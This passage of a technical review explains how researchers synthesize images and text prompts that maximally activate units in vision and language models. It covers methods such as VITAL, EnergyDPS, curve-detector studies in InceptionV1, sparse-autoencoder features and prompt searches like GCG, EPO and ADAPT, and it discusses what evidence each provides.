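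The comparison sorts the activations of each channel and matches them by rank, so the highest synthetic value gets the highest reference value as its target. For example, if a channel has the activations 9, 1, 8 and 7 at four positions of the synthetic image, and its sorted activations in the references average 6, 2, 1 and 0, the targets are 6, 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the mean of the squared differences, here (9 + 1 + 36 + 36) / 4 = 20.5, and the search reduces it by gradient descent. Most of the loss comes from the 8 and the 7, which correspond to the surplus ears. The comparison doesn't take positions into account, which may be why VITAL has trouble with complicated arrangements such as an ambulance.

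Matching all activations would also copy things that accompany a pattern, like the grass behind an animal. To avoid this for hidden units, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score before sorting. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the chosen unit, dividing its activation among the neurons that contributed to it. If grass contributes nothing to an ear detector, its relevance is close to zero and the search leaves it out.

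Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with MACO, with the 2017 method, and with DeepInversion, a 2020 method that combines activation statistics with a high class score. They measured how often the network under study assigned an image to the intended class, and how often CLIP did. CLIP is a separate model from OpenAI that matches images to descriptions. The table gives both percentages for ResNet-50 and ViT-L-32, a large vision transformer.

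| Images | ResNet-50, by the network itself | ResNet-50, by CLIP | ViT-L-32, by the network itself | ViT-L-32, by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 65.8 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |

CLIP's figures are more informative because the search never used CLIP. VITAL's images for ResNet-50 score close to real photographs. VITAL's lead over MACO is harder to interpret. Fel and colleagues had found that other classifiers recognized more than 80 percent of MACO's images for ResNetV2, but in this comparison ResNet-50 recognizes fewer than a third of the MACO images made to excite its own units. The networks and image sizes differ, but such a large gap suggests that MACO depends heavily on its settings.

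For 90 hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues compared the activation on synthetic images with the activation on each neuron's 50 strongest real images. The synthetic image produced the higher activation in about 56 percent of comparisons for VITAL and about 26 percent for MACO. This is surprising because only MACO is designed to maximize activation. Its search apparently often stops well below the maximum.

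Their first user study had 58 participants and three tasks:

- Given a class name, participants rated how well the images showed it. VITAL received scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 roughly ten times as often as the other methods.
- Given real patches that strongly activate a hidden unit, they rated how well the synthetic images matched. VITAL's lead over MACO was about as large.
- Given only an image, they described it in their own words. A text model then measured how close each description was to the true class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, and even its weakest images, at the 5 percent mark, scored about 0.5 compared with about 0.25.

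The free descriptions are the best evidence because they were given without any hint of the answer. The task with real patches favours VITAL because VITAL builds its images to resemble such patches.

The second study, with 42 participants, used the same task with covered photographs as the MACO study. For four class units, participants chose correctly 100 percent of the time with VITAL or DeepInversion, 92.9 percent with MACO and 90.5 percent with the 2017 method. For nine hidden units, they chose correctly 95.2 percent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 percent with MACO and 87.3 percent with the 2017 method. These differences are small. If each method received 42 answers for the class units, as the percentages suggest, participants gave three wrong answers with MACO. VITAL's pictures are clearly easier to name, but the evidence that they help people predict a unit's response is much weaker.

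### EnergyDPS: many samples instead of one best image

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to looking for a single best image at all. As with the grey square and the static detector, the peak can look nothing like typical inputs. They ask instead how the whole population of natural images changes when images that excite the unit become more likely:

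q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability density of the image x among natural images, and s(x) is the unit's activation for x. Z is the average of exp(β s(x)) over natural images, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The number β ≥ 0 controls how much the activation counts. At β = 0, q equals p and the samples are natural images. As β grows, the samples shift towards images with high activation.

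Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 on 90 percent of images, 1 on the 9 percent that show tennis courts, and 3 on the 1 percent that show tennis balls up close. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9, 0.09 × 2.72 and 0.01 × 20.1, which add up to a Z of about 1.35, so 18 percent of the samples show courts and 15 percent show balls. With β = 2, 12 percent show courts and 72 percent show balls.

The formula gives the distribution q that is closest to p among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Keeping only the images above some threshold, as a search for dataset examples does, can reach the same average activation, but the resulting distribution is at least as far from p and is sensitive to the exact threshold.

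Nobody can write down p, so a method called EnergyDPS replaces it with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At each denoising step, EnergyDPS estimates what the finished image will look like and computes the unit's activation for that estimate. It then moves the unfinished image along the gradient by a small amount proportional to β. Exact sampling would need a correction at each noise level that is too hard to compute, so the samples follow q only approximately.

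Zhou and colleagues tried this on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, using units from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. For one feature, samples with moderate activation showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared consistently, while the surroundings varied more. A single best image would probably have shown only the ball.

A broader comparison used four images per method for each of 100 random features, with the methods tuned to similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. Four people and two AI models, who didn't know which method had made the images, scored from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four showed a common concept. The people gave EnergyDPS about 2.9 on average, and MACO and DiffExplainer about 2 each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also scored EnergyDPS highest. But the people's scores differed widely. One person gave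 EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The comparison with MACO is also weak evidence, because the paper's appendix describes its version of MACO as a direct optimization of pixels, which is not how the published method works.

DiffExplainer steers a diffusion model through its prompt, so it can only aim for things that prompts can express. Many features inside a network correspond to shapes or textures that are hard to put into words, and DiffExplainer's images often showed subjects that matched neither the real examples nor the other methods' images. DEXTER, a related method that searches over actual words, reached an activation of only 1.4 on a feature where the others reached about 15.

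### How much of the picture comes from the network?

A high score for clarity doesn't mean that a picture shows what excites its unit most. In the MACO study, more realistic images activated the unit less. On one vision transformer, removing the random crops raised the average logit from about 5 to 8.2, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 11.7. As the logit rose, the images became less similar to real photographs of their class.

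The standard version of VITAL produces a recognizable image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. When Görgün and colleagues weighted the activations by relevance, little remained except the cap and the colour of its spores. The rest of the mushroom helps a viewer recognize the image but apparently contributes little to the class score.

The results also depend on the choice of reference images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the references, the share of resulting images that CLIP recognized fell from 66.6 to 47.3 percent. ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9 percent of them to the intended class, so its classifications barely reflected the visible change in the images.

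Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another barely moved, from 6.78 to 6.74. With the face model, EnergyDPS still scored higher than their version of MACO on both measures, although most of the 100 features presumably have nothing to do with faces. Image quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a picture represents the feature. Zhou and colleagues say readers should interpret the pictures relative to the chosen prior.

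The most direct evidence comes from adding a second influence to the sampler, a text prompt describing a great white shark. Images that gave a feature nearly the same activation, between 16.1 and 17.7, but matched the prompt to different degrees, had markedly different content. If very different pictures activate a feature equally, a viewer can't tell from the activation which parts of any one picture belong to the feature.

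A strong prior can also hide some of what a network responds to. A generator that produces only natural-looking images will never show that a network responds strongly to static. Fel and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both acknowledge that an informative picture may sometimes have to look unnatural.

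## What have researchers found with synthetic images?

In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues searched for images that would strongly activate a classifier's "dumbbell" unit, and the resulting pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training photographs might not have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They hoped that pictures like these would help engineers find such faults. Ordinary testing would not reveal this fault if the test photographs also showed only dumbbells being held.

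The pictures were useful because they revealed the arms without anyone having to suspect them beforehand. But the explanation was a guess, since the blog post doesn't report a check of the training photographs. The pictures also show only that arms raise the score for "dumbbell". The network might still recognize a dumbbell without them, which researchers could test with photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor. The later experiment with school buses and terriers gave stronger evidence about the role of training data, because the researchers changed the training classes and the pictures changed too.

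### From edges to animal snouts

Researchers have studied InceptionV1, a Google classifier from 2014 also known as GoogLeNet, in unusual detail. They usually call each of its channels a neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. Most neurons in the first layer respond to edges or to contrasts between colours. Many in the second layer respond to an edge regardless of which side is darker. About a quarter of the neurons in the third layer respond to longer lines, and others respond to tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer has detectors for larger curves, small circles and triangles, and the fifth has detectors for fur, very small heads and the boundaries between objects.

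The appendix to *Feature Visualization* continues with the later layers, where the synthetic images show dog eyes and bookshelves, then wheels and palm trees, then snouts and restaurant dishes. From about this depth, some neurons also respond to unrelated things, such as one that responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. In the last layer the appendix covers, the images are mostly "nonsensical collages". The usual summary that edges lead to textures, patterns and finally parts of objects therefore fits the early and middle layers much better than the last ones.

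Olah and colleagues studied neurons using synthetic images, dataset examples and the weights that connect each neuron to its neighbours, though they spent only a few minutes on some neurons. They compare a neuron's synthetic image to a variable name in a computer program, which is easier to remember than a number but doesn't describe everything the variable does. For example, the synthetic images for triangle detectors show triangles, but later layers often seem to use these neurons just to detect several edges at once, or as one of many signs of a convex boundary.

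### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The most thorough study of this kind concerns ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, expected to understand them in a week and spent months on them. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons really track properties that people can name, and curves made a good test case because they are easy to draw. The synthetic images suggested that each neuron detects curves in one orientation. Cammarata and colleagues checked this in several ways, using neuron 379 for the most laborious ones:

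- They generated several synthetic images per neuron and rewarded differences between them. All the images still showed curves.
- They sampled real images from the whole range of activations. Neuron 379 was active in only 11 percent of cases. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the synthetic image, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation inhibited the neuron most.
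- Many of the strongest images showed clocks, so they checked which part of each image was responsible. They multiplied the activation of every neuron in the previous layer by its weight, which gives its contribution to neuron 379, and synthesized a picture of these contributions. The pictures showed curves.
- Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The four groups tended to have different activations.
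- They rotated real images. As one neuron's activation fell, that of the neuron for the next orientation rose.
- They drew artificial curves. Some raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on real images. The neurons tolerated a wide range of radii and largely ignored colour and brightness.
- They drew angles, which excited the neurons less than curves did. The activation rose as they rounded off the corner.

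The network's weights provide further evidence. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that each curve neuron has positive weights from simpler curve detectors of a similar orientation, arranged along the arc, and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. Later layers use the curve neurons to detect circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then used this account to set the weights of a small network by hand. Its artificial neurons responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations much as the originals did.

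These checks can fail independently. For example, a bad regularizer could distort the synthetic images but would not affect the hand labels or the drawn curves. Together, the checks are strong evidence that curves cause the strong activations, but weaker evidence about the cause of the weak ones, which are far more common. To take both into account, Cammarata and colleagues measured how much each group of images contributes to the neuron's average output. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on 90 images and 90 on one other image, that single image is about 1 percent of the cases but contributes half of the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of neuron 379's output, so a large share came from images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves of the right kind.

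Most images labelled as curves also activated the neuron weakly or not at all, so a curve is poor evidence that the neuron will be strongly active, even though strong activation is good evidence of a curve. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors. After labelling hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether faint curves were real, and the pictures of the neuron's inputs showed subtle curves that the labels had missed. This explanation is plausible, but if researchers can use the neuron's own inputs to correct the labels, the labels can hardly count as evidence against the hypothesis. Labels from several people would have been a better test.

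The study also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The synthetic images contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which Cammarata and colleagues call combing. Combing appears in many networks, and nobody knows why. The lines might reflect the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, or they might be a by-product of the way the network builds curve detectors from edge detectors. A viewer can't tell from the image alone whether the lines are part of what the neuron detects.

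### When one image is not enough

The curve neurons kept producing the same kind of picture, but many others do not. One example is the fur channel whose first image looked like a dog's head. To get the more varied images that corrected this impression, *Feature Visualization* adds a diversity term to the activations that the search maximizes:

C = − Σ (G(i) · G(j)) / (‖G(i)‖ ‖G(j)‖), with the sum running over all pairs of different images i and j

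Here G(i) is a table for image i with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer. Each entry is the product of the two channels' activations at each position, summed over all positions. The table records which patterns occur together in the image, but not where they occur. The fraction measures how similar two tables are, and is 1 if they have the same proportions.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for eyes and one for fur, and an image activates both at a single position, with an activation of 1 each. All four entries of its table are then 1. A second image with the same eyes and fur in another corner has the same table, so moving them leaves the similarity at 1. If the second image contains only fur, its table has a single 1 and three zeros, and the similarity falls to 1 / (2 × 1) = 0.5. The search will therefore drop the eyes from one of the images if this doesn't reduce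 the activation too much.

For one neuron, this produced several types of ball, which are at least related. For the polysemantic neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, it produced all three. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The two descriptions differ slightly, which shows that even experts have some freedom in naming what they see. Both include cars, and Olah and colleagues argue that no subtle property connects the cars to the cats. The pictures show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things.

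The diversity term has no way of knowing which differences are natural. A person might want one picture of a football and another of a golf ball, but the search can satisfy the formula with balls that mix the two. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, took the differences from real photographs instead, by varying the image from which the search starts. For an output class, their method works as follows:

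1. Run the class's roughly 1,300 training photographs through the network and record the 4,096 activations that each one causes in a late layer.
2. Compress these activations to two numbers per photograph, so that photographs the network represents similarly lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster, and start a separate search from each of the ten blurry averages.

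The images for the "grocery store" unit showed rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. Those for the "bell pepper" unit showed red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. These images had more natural colours and more coherent objects than those of earlier methods. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary search does not specify which kind of pepper to draw, so different parts of the image develop into fragments of different kinds. This may be another reason why earlier images contained scattered pieces of pepper.

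They found a similar pattern in hidden layers, using the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that most activated each neuron. Neurons in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety. From the third layer on, the differences grew from small changes of pose and colour to quite different scenes, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches far away.

However, a search that begins with an average of 15 shop fronts is likely to end with a shop front, so the method can't reveal anything missing from the photographs. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, so ten pictures don't mean that a unit responds to ten kinds of thing. Some of the "grocery store" pictures even got a higher score for "custard apple" or "fig". This is understandable, because many of the training photographs for "grocery store" show little except fruit.

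### From neurons to directions

More pictures per neuron make it easier to notice that a neuron is polysemantic, but they don't make the neuron easier to study. *Zoom In* points out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues also found a case where the network itself seems to mix the meanings. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

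In such a case, a combination of neurons can be a better unit than any single one. Suppose a dog raises neuron A by 2 and neuron B by 1, while a car raises A by 1 and B by 2. Both neurons respond to both things, but the combination 2A − B is 3 for the dog and 0 for the car, and 2B − A is 0 for the dog and 3 for the car. Researchers call such a weighted combination a direction, because its weights define a direction in the space of all possible activations. Activation maximization works for directions as well as for neurons. For example, *Feature Visualization* reports that adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics gives a black-and-white mosaic.

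The right weights are hard to find. Random directions often produced interpretable pictures, but less often than single neurons did, and in 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions. Sparse autoencoders can learn directions from data. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the 2020 overview had covered. To avoid judging features only by their strongest examples, Gorton sampled real images from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's highest activation.

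The results improved on the curve neurons, which are the best-understood neurons in the network. There are orientations that no single curve neuron covers well, and some SAE features respond to drawn curves in exactly these orientations. InceptionV1 also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split one of them into a feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty on active features, the third became weaker and the other two stronger. This suggests that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, but also shows that the dictionary depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples, so we can't tell from it how often the features are clearer than neurons.

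An SAE feature with a clear picture may still be unimportant for the network's answer. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) studied features in ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier, further trained on ten easily distinguished classes. Activation maximization of one feature produced images of round objects with the dimpled texture of golf balls. Flovik then tested what several features do by weakening the connections from the last hidden layer in proportion to each neuron's part in the feature. Weakening the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left accuracy on the other classes almost unchanged.

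Another feature responded to towers, on churches and on old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it made the classifier worse at recognizing petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, presumably because churches have other distinctive parts, such as steeples and stained glass. The feature's strongest images included both churches and pumps, so they could not have revealed this difference. Flovik's edit also weakens any other information those neurons carry, but the small effects on most other classes suggest that this mattered little here.

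### Features inside an image generator

Most of this work concerns classifiers, but researchers can use the same approach on networks that generate images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that removes noise over many time-steps. The model works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. A unit may respond to different things at different time-steps, so for each unit Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose up to three time-steps at which it was most often among the 20 most active units.

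Their search adjusts the latent instead of the pixels, which is about ten times faster because the gradient doesn't have to pass through the decoder. It starts from an image that the model generates while the researchers amplify the unit. It then follows the gradient for 100 steps, with some of the usual regularizers and a penalty that keeps the latent in the range the decoder can handle. For some units, it also adds as much noise as the model expects at the chosen time-step. When they started from random noise instead, the search produced only noise for every unit they tested.

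They compared raw channels of one layer with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the same layer. One raw channel produced a mixture of animal eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Another produced butterfly shapes at one time-step and noise at the other two. The SAE features gave clearer pictures, including human figures, roses, cables and the foam of a waterfall. Feature 9984 produced delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The real images that activated it had no object or texture in common, but they were composed along the same diagonal, which would have been easy to miss without the synthetic images.

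The best of these images reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. That is weak evidence for the diagonal interpretation, because the two raw channels also reached roughly three times the top of their normal ranges, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski concluded that the search had found unnatural inputs for those channels. It is more persuasive that the strokes appeared at all three time-steps and from different random starts. The starting images had no consistent diagonal, so the search didn't inherit it from them. Images with the same strokes at other angles would test the interpretation directly, as the drawn curves did for the curve neurons.

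The researchers judged the pictures by eye, in only one layer of one model. They tuned the method on the first 30 channels and the first 30 SAE features, and discuss only two of each in detail. They also chose different regularizers for channels and SAE features, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. The first raw channel may be less mixed than they suggest. Its real examples and synthetic images all showed animals, so it could be a detector for animals in general.

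### Testing synthetic images on brains

Neuroscientists use activation maximization to test models of the visual system. They fit a network-based model to recorded brain responses, synthesize images that it predicts will produce a strong response, and test the prediction by showing the images to an animal or a person. Walker, Sinz and colleagues, in *Inception in visual cortex*, synthesized images that drove the targeted cells in mice significantly better than comparison stimuli did. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, pushed the activity of targeted sites in V4, an intermediate visual area of the primate brain, beyond naturally occurring levels. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, extended the approach to people in a brain scanner. They predicted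 responses from about 78,000 activations in a successor of InceptionV1 and synthesized images for five brain regions. The images for a region that responds to faces contained recognizable parts of faces. In both participants, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions, but the difference was statistically significant in only three regions for one person and one for the other. Images based on the predicted responses of four people also worked on four different people, with significant differences in three regions. These comparisons in people were all with synthetic images made for other regions, so they don't show that the images excite a region more than the best photographs would.

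## Can the same be done with text, for language models?

Activation maximization changes an image a little at a time, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Text doesn't allow similarly small changes, because a token is either in the sequence or not.

A language model looks up a list of continuous numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and its layers compute everything from these lists. BERT has 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 numbers in each embedding. A search can follow the gradient to adjust these numbers, as it does with pixels, but it usually ends at numbers that aren't any token's embedding.

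### Points between words

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, ran such a search for 924 of BERT's neurons. The search built one artificial word per neuron and could mix tokens in any proportions to do so. The researchers also tried every real token to find the one that activated each neuron most. The artificial words produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real tokens, so replacing an artificial word with a real token loses at least 97 percent of the activation on average. The real token nearest to the artificial word was the most activating one for only 0.3 percent of the neurons.

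Baeumel and colleagues take the gap as strong evidence that single neurons don't encode words, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because BERT never receives points between embeddings in ordinary use. They used no regularizer, and they acknowledge that their artificial words may be adversarial inputs, like the static that produces high activations in an image classifier.

The search worked better when it targeted many neurons at once. For each of 100 words, the researchers chose the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation on any word, and then maximized the group's average activation. In 67 percent of cases, the result was closer to the original word than to any other.

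Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to make the search settle on real tokens by itself. Their input was a weighted mixture of tokens. To get the weights, they divided each token's score by a number called the temperature and applied a softmax. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 the higher-scoring token's weight is more than 0.9999. The search starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it until one token remains.

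This worked for some neurons and failed for others. In one test that changed a single word of a sentence, the word that activated the neuron most was "hands", but the search gave it very little weight early on and could not return to it. The search ended with three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. For another neuron, the word "for" produced a high activation, but the tokens with the most similar embeddings did not. A gradient helps little in such a case, because the activation doesn't rise as the search gets near the right word.

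### Swapping one token at a time

More recent methods test only real tokens and use the gradient to decide which ones to try. Let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing token u with token v changes that embedding from E(u) to E(v), so the estimated change in activation is

Δa ≈ g · (E(v) − E(u))

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, g is (2, −1), and the current token's embedding is (1, 1). Swapping in a token with embedding (2, 0) has an estimated effect of 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, and swapping in one with embedding (0, 3) has an estimated effect of −4. A single backward pass computes g for every position, which is enough to estimate the effects of about 366,000 possible swaps for a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary the size of BERT's.

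These estimates assume a small change, but swapping a word is a large one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm from 2023, therefore uses them only to shortlist possible swaps. It runs a random sample of these through the model, keeps the one that works best, and repeats the process from the new prompt.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) checked the gradient estimates on 50 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Tokens at the top of the shortlist were hardly more likely to raise the activation than tokens further down, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement because a few of them raised it a lot. Some tokens with very poor estimates, mostly punctuation and formatting, also raised the activation.

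### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish, with fragments of several languages and stray punctuation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which also rewards fluent text. For a prompt t of n tokens, EPO maximizes

L(t) = f(t) − λ C(t), with C(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

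Here f(t) is the unit's activation, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. C(t) is the cross-entropy, which is low when the text is predictable. A token with a probability of 0.25 contributes 1.39 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9. In 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large collection of text, the cross-entropy averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues consider prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 reasonably normal.

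The number λ plays the same role as the strength of a regularizer for images, and the best value differs from unit to unit. For one neuron, EPO found a prompt with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16, and another with 7.34 and 3.48. With λ = 0.1, their scores are 9.34 and 6.99, so the less fluent prompt wins. With λ = 1, they are 2.00 and 3.86, and the fluent one wins. EPO avoids the choice by searching with several values at once:

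1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens for each position in each prompt.
3. Make 32 copies of every prompt, and replace one token in each copy with a shortlisted one.
4. Run the 256 new prompts through the model, and keep the best one for each λ. The same prompt may win for several values.
5. After every 30 rounds, pick a random λ between 0.67 and 6, keep only the best prompt for that value, and discard the others.
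6. Stop after 300 rounds.

The surviving prompts form a trade-off curve, from fluent text with moderate activation to strange text with high activation. The researcher can then choose among them.

Step 5 restarts the search because it often gets stuck. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search never replaces both. A restart makes the curve much worse at first, but Thompson and colleagues found that within ten rounds it was typically better than before at every point. The results still depend heavily on luck. In 60 runs on the same neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a low activation from a single run is weak evidence about the neuron.

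### A neuron that responds to "for example"

Those 60 runs targeted neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model with about 12 billion weights. Nearly all the prompts that activated it most strongly contained a phrase that introduces an example. The table shows the relevant part of six of these prompts.

| Part of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
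| (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |

The neuron also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple". Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with the 64 strongest dataset examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset examples did.

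A corpus of that size may well contain "exmaple". But a list of the strongest passages won't include it if correctly spelled phrases activate the neuron more, so a researcher would have to think to search for it. Doubled phrases such as "ie for example" are even rarer, because a writer has no reason to use both. They suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, much as a classifier's "bell pepper" unit responds to additional patches of green skin. Thompson and colleagues suspect that separate parts of the network detect "example" and "i.e.". Researchers could test this by silencing those parts.

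The table is also misleading. The neuron responded mainly to examples only at activations above 5, about half of the maximum, and many unrelated prompts produced activations up to that level. Someone who had seen only the strongest prompts would expect the neuron to barely activate on text without examples. Finding out what it usually responds to would require sampling real text across the whole range of activations, as Cammarata and colleagues did with images for the curve neurons.

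For neuron 1000 in layer 3, even the prompts that activated it most had no common theme. Some contained words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", others contained list numbers, and others the word "depending". EPO exceeded the highest activation in the corpus, 4.6, but its prompts made it no easier to say what the neuron responds to.

### Testing the search on SAE features

Since single neurons are often polysemantic, later studies mostly target SAE features. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They were chosen by hand to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The task is to produce fluent text that activates a given feature as strongly as possible. Only prompts with a cross-entropy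 between 3 and 9 count, and the lower limit is meant to exclude repetitive text.

Graham and colleagues also tried two ways of changing many tokens at once, to free EPO from dead ends. In EPO-Assist, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the current prompts every 50 rounds and proposes new ones. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, along with some random others, and a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text rewrites the rest.

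The detailed results cover 102 features of Gemma. Standard EPO produced a higher activation than the strongest corpus examples on about 95 percent of the features. It also beat GPT-4o working alone on 97 percent, although GPT-4o had seen both the corpus examples and a description of the feature. EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60 percent and EPO-Assist on 57 percent, which are modest gains for a sample of this size.

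On average, EPO's prompts activated a feature 3.1 times as strongly as the best corpus example. Part of this margin probably comes from unnatural text. Graham and colleagues chose the limit of 9 to match text written by people, but it is almost five standard deviations above the average that Thompson and colleagues measured on the Pile. The two studies used different models and prompt lengths, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

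Some of EPO's prompts corrected a wrong impression of a feature. The corpus examples for one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past. Another feature had a description on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, that misled GPT-4o. EPO's prompts showed that this feature responds mostly to the number 1.

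### ADAPT: a better starting point

Cardoso and colleagues focused on dead ends. When they ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the results typically differed by 20 percent of the strongest corpus activation. In 62 percent of comparisons, starting from a prompt written by a language model led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens.

Their method, ADAPT, therefore begins with a beam search, which needs no gradient. The search starts from single tokens, extends them with tokens the model predicts are likely to come next, and keeps only the most activating prompts at each step. It also inserts tokens in the middle of prompts, because ADAPT measures the activation at the last token. If a feature responds only to one word, a search that could only add tokens to the end would tend to repeat that word without improving the text before it.

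ADAPT then improves ten prompts of ten tokens for 25 rounds. In each round, it randomly chooses whether to select replacement tokens using the gradient, as GCG does, or take them from the model's own predictions, which can include useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low. The prompts belong to three groups, and each group always keeps its own best prompts, so that variations of one early success can't take over the search.

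ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It beat EPO on 78.6 percent of them and beam search alone on 84 percent. GCG was the strongest of the older methods in the early layers, and beam search was slightly better than GCG in the last ones, which helps explain why combining the two worked.

In the same comparison, GCG beat EPO on 63 percent of the features, whereas in *ContextBench* EPO beat GCG on 92 percent. The results probably differ mostly because the set-ups treated fluency differently and gave the methods different numbers of attempts. Graham and colleagues excluded prompts that weren't fluent enough, which removed most of GCG's, and gave GCG one prompt to work on while EPO had eight. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency and ran GCG on six separate prompts.

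### Does the text need to be fluent?

Thompson and colleagues added the fluency term because they expected people to have trouble interpreting gibberish. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent prompts reveal more about a model's mechanisms and are more likely to occur in practice. Cardoso and colleagues tested a fluency penalty and found that it didn't make the search more successful or its results easier to interpret.

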